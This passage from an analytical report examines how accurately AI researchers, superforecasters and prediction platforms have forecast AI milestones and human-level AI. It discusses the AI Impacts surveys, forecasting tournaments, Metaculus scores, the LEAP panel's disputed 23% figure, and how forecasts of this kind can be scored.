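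The shift towards later dates did not begin straight after 2016. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences and re-surveyed some of the original respondents. Forecasts for several near-term milestones were earlier than in 2016. GPT-2 and Pluribus were recent news at the time, which may help explain the earlier dates. Only 45 people in the 2022 panel had also answered in 2016, so differences between the surveys may partly reflect who took part.

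By October 2023, respondents had moved their dates earlier for 21 of the 32 shared milestones and later for 11. On average, dates moved one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed since the previous survey, the expected wait fell by a little over two years. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 milestones at least an even chance of being met within ten years, including folding laundry and beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play.

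That revision was in the right direction for language and code, but far too small for the open problem in mathematics. It is harder to assess for physical tasks because the ten-year forecasts run to 2033. Across all the surveys, researchers have tended to date milestones in language, coding and mathematics too late, and those in games and household robotics too early. The 2022 respondents came closer on mathematics than earlier respondents had, but both they and the 2023 respondents still dated it too late.

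The published news about the 2024 survey adds little on this question. Portfolio reports that the 50% date for HLMI moved five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042, but gives no dates for individual milestones. These could have moved by a very different amount, as they did in the 2023 survey, when the average milestone moved only one year earlier and HLMI moved 13.

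## How did experts do on questions with stricter resolution criteria?

Judging the 2016 milestones requires deciding what "feasible" means and how good a demonstration must be, so an expert may look wrong only because the judge was strict. Other forecasting projects tie each question to a named test and a date, which leaves the judge much less to decide. On those questions, AI experts again underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. In the largest tournament, they still did better on AI questions than superforecasters, generalists with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

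### What a strict question specifies

A strict question specifies a test, a score to forecast, a date and a source for the result. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned several such questions about MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests. Forecasters predicted the highest accuracy anyone would credibly claim for an AI system by 30 June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt took the answer, 69.6%, from a published paper.

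This question counted only published scores, unlike a feasibility question. If every lab had lost interest in the test, the record would not have changed, and anyone who expected a higher score would have been wrong.

AI's score in the summer of 2023 was about 70%, 80% or 84%, depending on what help the system was allowed. The paper that reported 69.6% also described a method that added about ten points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. Soon afterwards, other researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One of the question designers said this didn't count, because a program with a calculator can try 1,000 possible answers. A judge can decide which score counts by reading the rules if everyone had the same rules, but the designer noted that the version on Metaculus may have left out the ban on calculators.

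### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and encouraged them to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

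| AI question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are best read as the probability each group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, not 100%, because half of all outcomes should exceed the forecast's median. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore hardly an error, and a figure of 25% or lower, like theirs for MMLU, should occur one time in four. The superforecasters were much too cautious on all four questions.

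Some of the experts' advantage came from knowing the latest results. In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. Google's Minerva model had just raised that record from 7% to 50%, and Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had failed to predict this jump or take it into account. They raised their forecasts by the final round, when the experts' median was 80%. One participant wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result months before the public did.

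#### Gold at the olympiad

Participants forecast the year AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad, and the institute counted AI systems' gold-level performance in July 2025 as a win. Even people who expected fast progress had thought this unlikely. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a blog post from early 2022, describes a wager in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took the side of faster progress with a forecast of 16%.

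The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) awards medals to school students, so a judge has to accept an AI score that would have earned a student gold. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes part of the criteria for a similar Metaculus question, which require that an AI system "competes well enough on an IMO test."

AI narrowly met the standard. Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. If both models had solved one fewer, the question would probably have stayed open for another year.

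The clear verdict is weaker evidence about AI's progress than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the organisers had chosen two problems as hard as the sixth, the same models would probably have fallen short of gold, and the forecasters would have looked more accurate.

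A small change in wording can also affect whether a result settles a question. In 2021 Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. The July 2025 results from Google and OpenAI settled the other question but left this one open because their models were private. At that time, forecasters on the open-source question expected success in August 2026.

#### Accuracy over all 38 questions

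The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute scored all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles (own calculation). A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than both groups, averaging 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

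The climate questions help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They predicted $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as well as insight.

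Individual forecasters in either group did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked poorly for MATH, where the record rose from 50% to 69.6% in about a year. Extending the trend is harder to beat when forecasting AI. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 underestimated progress on the Cybench hacking test, and Epoch AI suspects they did so because they focused on its difficulty instead of extending the trend.

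The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th (own calculation). There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and no evidence that it beat the trend. Its advantage over individuals is encouraging for the AI Impacts surveys, which also publish combined forecasts. But combining forecasts only cancels errors in opposite directions, so it cannot correct an error that most people share, as on olympiad gold, where nearly everyone leaned the same way.

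The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risks deserved more trust. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, individual accuracy scores depend a good deal on luck, so a weak link could have gone undetected.

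#### How much four questions can show

Four questions are a small sample even if they are independent. Suppose a group was well calibrated and the questions had nothing to do with each other. Its four probabilities would then behave like random numbers between 0 and 1. The experts' four add up to 0.985 and the superforecasters' to 0.389, and the chance of a total that low is

Experts: 0.985⁴ / 24 ≈ 4%

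Superforecasters: 0.389⁴ / 24 ≈ 0.1% (own calculations).

But the questions are closely related. Better language models raise scores in mathematics, exams and reading together, so anyone who underestimates those models will be wrong on all four questions. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the four questions would amount to one, and averages as low as 24.6% and 9.7% would occur about 25% and 10% of the time.

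Taken alone, the experts' record could be due to bad luck, but the superforecasters' record is harder to explain that way. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four are not either group's whole record on AI.

### Earlier contests

In Steinhardt's first contest, in 2021, forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, predicted that the record on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. The actual record was 50.3%.

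That result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters were still overconfident, because they had given very little chance to a score that was achieved in time.

In 2023, Steinhardt again compared several groups of forecasters. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters. His ranking of the tournament groups was provisional, because they had forecast scores for 2024 and he had to use Metaculus's newer predictions in place of the outcome. He also had an interest in his own ranking. But the institute's later results also showed that the experts did better than the superforecasters on these tests.

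He also suggested that experts forecast better when they write down probabilities and have something to gain from being right. The experts he had considered too cautious in 2022 had mostly given him their views in informal conversations. If he is right, the quick answers in the AI Impacts surveys may understate how well researchers could forecast with more time and a reward for accuracy. The evidence is weak, because experts who volunteer for a tournament may already be better forecasters.

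#### Metaculus and the score of 0.237

Metaculus offers a larger sample. In early 2023, a critic calculated that its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions about AI, and called this near chance. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only a small subset of its questions. On all 64 resolved questions, the community forecast scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182.

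Both scores beat the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but a constant forecast is again a harder test. If 30% of the 64 events had happened, someone who gave each of them a 30% chance would have scored

0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 (own calculation),

almost the same as the community.

A mediocre score can also reflect difficult questions. Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score still came out worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The critic was wrong to treat the score as evidence that forecasters knew nothing, but 64 questions are too few to show that they were well calibrated.

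The evidence is stronger for the 88 questions that asked for a quantity, such as a test score. Metaculus graded them with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole range of possible answers. It treats the forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each value x, about whether the outcome will be x or lower. If F(x) is the forecast probability and the range runs from 0 to 1, then

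score = ∫₀¹ [F(x) − I(x)]² dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the outcome was x or lower and 0 if it was higher. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who considered every value in the range equally likely. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size, though few people who follow AI would be as ignorant as that comparison assumes.

#### Which kinds of progress forecasters missed

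In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 had resolved. He found no bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Some of the hardware errors probably came from temporary shortages, when cryptocurrency miners were buying the same chips.

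Prieto concluded that the forecasters had only narrowly beaten chance, since about 70% of their forecasts did better than treating every value as equally likely. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus pointed out that this figure is better than it sounds. Someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice will do better than a forecast that treats every total as equally likely only two times in three, because the rarer totals sometimes come up.

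### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, and technical staff at frontier AI companies, who are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds.

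Most of the panel's deadlines are at the end of 2026 or later, and some of its questions depend on what the panellists themselves will think by then. As with milestones not yet due, early results can show only that a forecast was too low.

Experts have already underestimated AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard section in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

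The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so the experts expected AI to solve about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the experts answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure precisely how much AI had improved.

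The panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The longest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' forecast implied a doubling roughly every seven months (own calculation).

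On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was close to the year-end forecasts with more than seven months to go. It was above the public's forecast and slightly below the experts'. Both the coding question and the METR question run until 31 December 2026, so the final errors remain unknown.

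OpenAI's work on fluid flow may settle another of the panel's questions. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. If OpenAI's September 2026 proof stands, this happened about 14 years before the deadline. A 60% forecast would then add only 0.16 to the sum of squared gaps, the same as if AI had succeeded in December 2039, because scoring a question with a single distant deadline doesn't capture whether forecasters expected the event much too late.

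### What strict criteria cost

A model can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out that many popular mathematics tests are available online, so a high score may come partly from memory. These tests also don't check whether a model can write a proof. Their benchmark, MathArena, uses problems from new contests as they take place, which protects against memorised answers. However, the difficulty can change from one contest to the next, as it did with the olympiad.

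Tests can also contain mistakes. Murphy and colleagues asked experts to predict AI scores on FrontierMath, and the median expert predicted 75% by 2030. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Correcting an answer key can raise a model's score even if the model has not improved. Whoever resolves the 2030 forecast will have to decide which version counts, even though naming a test was supposed to avoid such judgements.

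Comparisons between AI systems and people can also go out of date. ForecastBench measures how well AI systems forecast events, using superforecasters as the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases the conclusion in its title on an estimate of how superforecasters would do now, because the institute last collected their predictions in 2024. The institute warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

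The expert panel asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, and the institute's summary gave the impression that they expected this soon. Good Judgment (2026) objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report was much more nuanced. Good Judgment manages the pool of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people see their abilities.

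These problems make it risky to treat a high score as proof of a broad ability, but they do not excuse the forecasters' errors. Participants were predicting published scores, and they could have considered the possibility that models would memorise answers. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the olympiad result, because the organisers set new problems every year. Both groups had given that result a lower probability than the actual outcome of any other question.

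## Can forecasts of human-level AI be scored, and do milestone results help?

Researchers have given thousands of forecasts of human-level AI, but all of them concern a single event. Until it happens, evaluators can show only that some people expected it too soon, as they already can for several old surveys.

### Surveys whose dates have passed

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years away "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results from his graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people.

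If the survey's figures are counts of respondents, 37 of the 62 (60%) named a date no later than 2022 and were too early. If the figures are percentages, 37% were too early and the answers of another 38% are missing. The respondents who said "more than 50 years" were right, but they would have been right whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or never.

The misses differ in size. Anyone who said 20 years was wrong by at least three decades, while those who said 50 could still be only a few years off. Michie also didn't ask for probabilities, so no one can calculate a Brier score. The 37 misses aren't independent evidence either, because one early breakthrough would have made most of these forecasts too late instead of too early.

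Müller and Bostrom also report votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked 50 years of AI research. Of 123 people asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, six said within ten years, which proved wrong in 2016. Three more chose a range that ends in 2031. Fifty people said more than 50 years, and another 50 said never, which events could refute but never confirm. Only 5% of the answers have failed so far, mainly because most people chose distant dates or never.

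At least one old forecast now looks too late. Müller and Bostrom describe a 2009 survey in which 21 people at a conference on general AI gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. AI has since reached gold-medal level in the mathematical olympiad, so it could surely pass a written exam of that kind.

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey, with 170 replies from four groups, asking when machines would be able to do most human professions. The median 50% date was 2040, but all four groups' 10% dates have passed:

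| Group | Median 10% date | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 |
| Attendees of two conferences on general AI | 2022 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 2023 | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 |

Few people would say that machines could do most professions by 2024, though the wording leaves some room for argument. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" referred to the number of professions or to the jobs that most people do. If the event did not happen, each group saw the outcome it had considered 90% likely, which counts very slightly in its favour.

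Müller and Bostrom expected their results to be unreliable. They cite Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) on the poor record of AI predictions, and add that people tend to say "25 years or so" whenever they are asked. The surveys fit that description only loosely. The typical forecast was about 50 years away in Michie's poll (if his figures are numbers of respondents), 27 or 28 in Müller and Bostrom's, and 45 in the first AI Impacts survey. Differences in definition explain only some of that spread.

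### How the 50% date has moved

In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for HLMI barely moved for six years, then moved 18 years earlier over two surveys. The 2024 figures are from Portfolio, and most of the others are from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
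| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reported that the forecast wait for human-level AI had become about eight years shorter since 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier.

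The 13-year drop in 2023 was too large to be sampling noise. The four venues added that year probably didn't cause it either, since researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with the outcome, whereas comparing it with a later revision only shows how the forecast changed. If HLMI arrives in 2065, for example, the 2016 respondents will have been closer than those who answered in 2024.

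A revision can still reveal an error if the forecaster could have predicted the change. People who expect next year's news to raise their estimate should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

The 2023 revision doesn't clearly fail that test. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 if a straight line joins the two points. A year later the figure for 2047 was 50%, a rise of 17 percentage points. For a forecaster who always updates correctly, the squared changes between now and the final outcome add up, on average, to

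p(1 − p) = 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.22.

The rise contributes 0.17² ≈ 0.03, or about 13% of the total (own calculations), so someone with sensible views could change their mind this much in a year if the news was surprising enough. Three moves in the same direction are also weak evidence, because that would happen one time in four if each move were equally likely to go either way.

The milestones give a better reason to suspect an error, because the 2022 respondents predicted that several tasks AI could already do, such as poker, were still years away. Some of the 2023 revision was therefore probably a late response to progress made before the 2022 survey, though we can't tell how much from the forecast dates for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

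Other forecasting methods have also moved towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, treats this agreement as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. But they are only partly independent, because survey respondents and prediction market traders saw the same product launches and could read each other's forecasts. They could all have overreacted together.

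### Two dates for nearly the same event

If jobs are made up of tasks, the chance of full automation by a given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, or very slightly lower if combining tasks into jobs takes extra work. The respondents' answers were nowhere near this. The 2023 survey gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Straight lines between the published dates give the following (own calculations):

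| By the year | Chance of HLMI | Chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 30% | 10% |
| 2047 | 50% | 15% |

If HLMI and full automation both become feasible by 2047, the squared error would be 0.25 for the HLMI forecast and 0.72 for the full-automation forecast. If neither does, the errors would be 0.25 and 0.02. Researchers could therefore look undecided on one question and either badly wrong or almost perfect on the other, even though a single development settled both.

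Grace and colleagues note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, which might justify part of the gap. But disruption risk could explain the whole gap at 2047 only if respondents put the chance of a disruption preventing full automation by then at about 70% (own calculation), and it is hard to believe that many did.

Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace their staff, rather than when full automation would be feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake, describing the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of that text, and the researchers who checked it missed the error, so someone answering a 15-minute questionnaire could easily have made it too.

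Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but reaching human level in one research area is easier than outperforming people at every task.

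AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that leaving out the full-automation answers biased its forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Quoting only 2042 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI is therefore misleading, because it omits their answers about full automation. Unless respondents saw a large difference between HLMI and full automation, at least one of the dates must be badly wrong.

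### What 2027 will show

The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027, so its first checkable date is close. If HLMI doesn't arrive by then, the result will hardly test the forecast. Compare the survey with a sceptic who put the chance at 1%. The survey gave a 90% chance to what happened and the sceptic gave 99%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

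Someone who had considered both forecasts equally credible should now think there is a 52% chance that the sceptic's is better. To favour the sceptic by 20 to one, a judge would need more than 30 independent forecasts like this, with none of the events happening (own calculations). HLMI is a single event, so it can never provide that many independent tests.

HLMI arriving by 2027 would be far more informative, because it would favour the survey by ten to one. Non-arrival would also count heavily against anyone who had been confident of an early date. It would favour the survey by nine to one over a forecaster who gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2027, since that forecaster gave non-arrival only 10%.

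Waiting longer gives only limited help in scoring these forecasts. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2047, the survey's forecast will have put the chance of that outcome at 50%. A sceptic who had put the chance of arrival at 10% would have put it at 90%, which is only 1.8 times as high (own calculation).

### Asking people whether it has happened

No test covers every human task, but forecasters can instead predict whether someone will say that human-level AI exists. For example, they could predict whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common but loosely defined name for human-level AI. The answer would be a clear yes or no, but people who agree completely about future machines could still give different forecasts because they disagree about whether Bostrom might set an unusually high standard or never comment.

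Whether a forecast of human-level AI is scored as correct already depends heavily on who judges it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, and 24% expected it within two years.

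The sample is small and may not be typical. If it were typical, a question decided by one randomly chosen researcher would have about a 22% chance of resolving "yes" today, and one decided by a majority vote of nine researchers would have about a 3% chance (own calculation). A panel is less sensitive to one person's standards, but it may also vote "no" for years after a substantial minority has become convinced.

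#### The disputed 23%

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a question whose answer depends on the panellists' future opinions. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, then forecast what percentage of the panel will say in December 2030 that each scenario best matches reality. The average expert forecast 23% for rapid progress.

In the panel's report, Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. But 23% was the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose "rapid", not the probability of that scenario being the closest match. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also that those people will be wrong.

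A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the problem. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the report had confused three quantities. Its main text gave the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described the chance that panellists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked for the share of panellists who would choose it.

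The difference can be large. Let r be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that will choose it anyway if it isn't. The expected share is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Three experts with very different views could all have answered 23% (own calculations):

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Chance of rapid progress that gives an answer of 23% |
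|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, as titotal points out. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and holds the views about the panel shown in the first row would do best under LEAP's squared-error rule by answering 36%, the average share. If LEAP used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case (own calculations).

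Few respondents probably worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it. Others may have simply given their own probability of rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the questionnaire, but it can't show what respondents meant.

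Bouchard also objected that the report had left out the words "best matching", which the institute agreed to restore. The other objection was that the slow scenario already includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, though slowly and with occasional help. A panellist who thinks AI has achieved less than that in 2030 will still have to choose "slow", so a majority for "slow" won't show that the scenario came true.

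The institute defended the design by saying that it wants to measure accuracy and that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that asking about the panel is useful when someone will say "rapid" whatever happens, because a forecast of their colleagues' answers is more informative than their own verdict. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that the criticism didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

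Both sides have a point, and organisers can accommodate both in one survey. titotal suggests asking experts directly for the chance of each scenario, then asking them to predict the panel's most common answer or the share of the panel who would recognise rapid progress if it came. Answers to the direct question can't be scored, but they show what each expert believes. Predictions about the panel can be scored, and they also show how far each expert trusts the panel.

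### From milestones to human-level AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Milestone forecasts are the obvious substitute, because the AI Impacts surveys ask the same groups of researchers about milestones and HLMI, in the same two formats. Habits such as giving round numbers are therefore likely to affect both kinds of answer.

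The milestones are also logically connected to HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better than people. That includes folding laundry, so HLMI can't be feasible before laundry folding is. If the milestones keep arriving later than expected, a forecast of early HLMI becomes less credible.

The connection is much weaker when milestones arrive early, because HLMI depends on the last task AI masters. In the pooled 2016 forecasts, the 50% date for publishable theorems was 2059, two years before HLMI, so mathematics looked like one of the final obstacles. AI has since advanced in mathematics far faster than respondents expected. But if robots don't outperform surgeons until 2070, HLMI can't arrive before then, however good AI becomes at proofs.

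This also limits the value of the experts' best result, their nearly correct total in Levermore's exercise. Errors in opposite directions on language and robotics could cancel out in that total, but they cannot for HLMI, because success in one area does not make up for failure in the other.

The same proportional error also amounts to more years in a longer forecast. Levermore's comparison gave weak evidence that the 2016 dates were not wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Even if that were certain and applied equally to HLMI, the 45-year wait could still be 30 to 67.5 years, which puts the 50% date between 2046 and about 2084 (own calculation). The 2024 respondents gave a date of 2042, which is 26 years after 2016. That wait is shorter than the original forecast by a factor of about 1.7, so researchers have revised their HLMI date by more than seemed consistent with the milestone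 results.

Respondents don't seem to base their HLMI dates on the milestones, since the HLMI date moved by 13 years in 2023 while the average milestone moved by only one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy showed no clear link with views about risks by 2100, which is another reason to doubt that milestone results help in judging HLMI forecasts.

A few wrong forecasts about games aren't enough reason to dismiss the HLMI forecasts, which may be easier in one respect. The date of a single milestone depends on incidental things, such as whether any lab works on Angry Birds, whereas many companies are trying to build human-level AI. Someone might therefore misjudge many small tasks and still be right about the general direction of progress. That doesn't make the forecast dates trustworthy, because someone can know the direction without knowing how long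 the hardest tasks will take.

Poor results on milestone forecasts therefore seem more informative than good ones. Researchers who cannot predict which tasks AI will master first are unlikely to know when HLMI will arrive. Good results show that researchers can forecast progress over the next few years, which is useful in itself, but HLMI may depend on discoveries that no one has made yet.

Surveys could make milestones more useful by asking respondents how their HLMI date would change if AI reached a particular milestone by a particular year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests something similar for governments, which could reconsider long timelines once AI completes software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. Survey respondents' HLMI forecasts still couldn't be scored before HLMI arrived, but a later survey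 could show whether respondents had revised them as they said they would.
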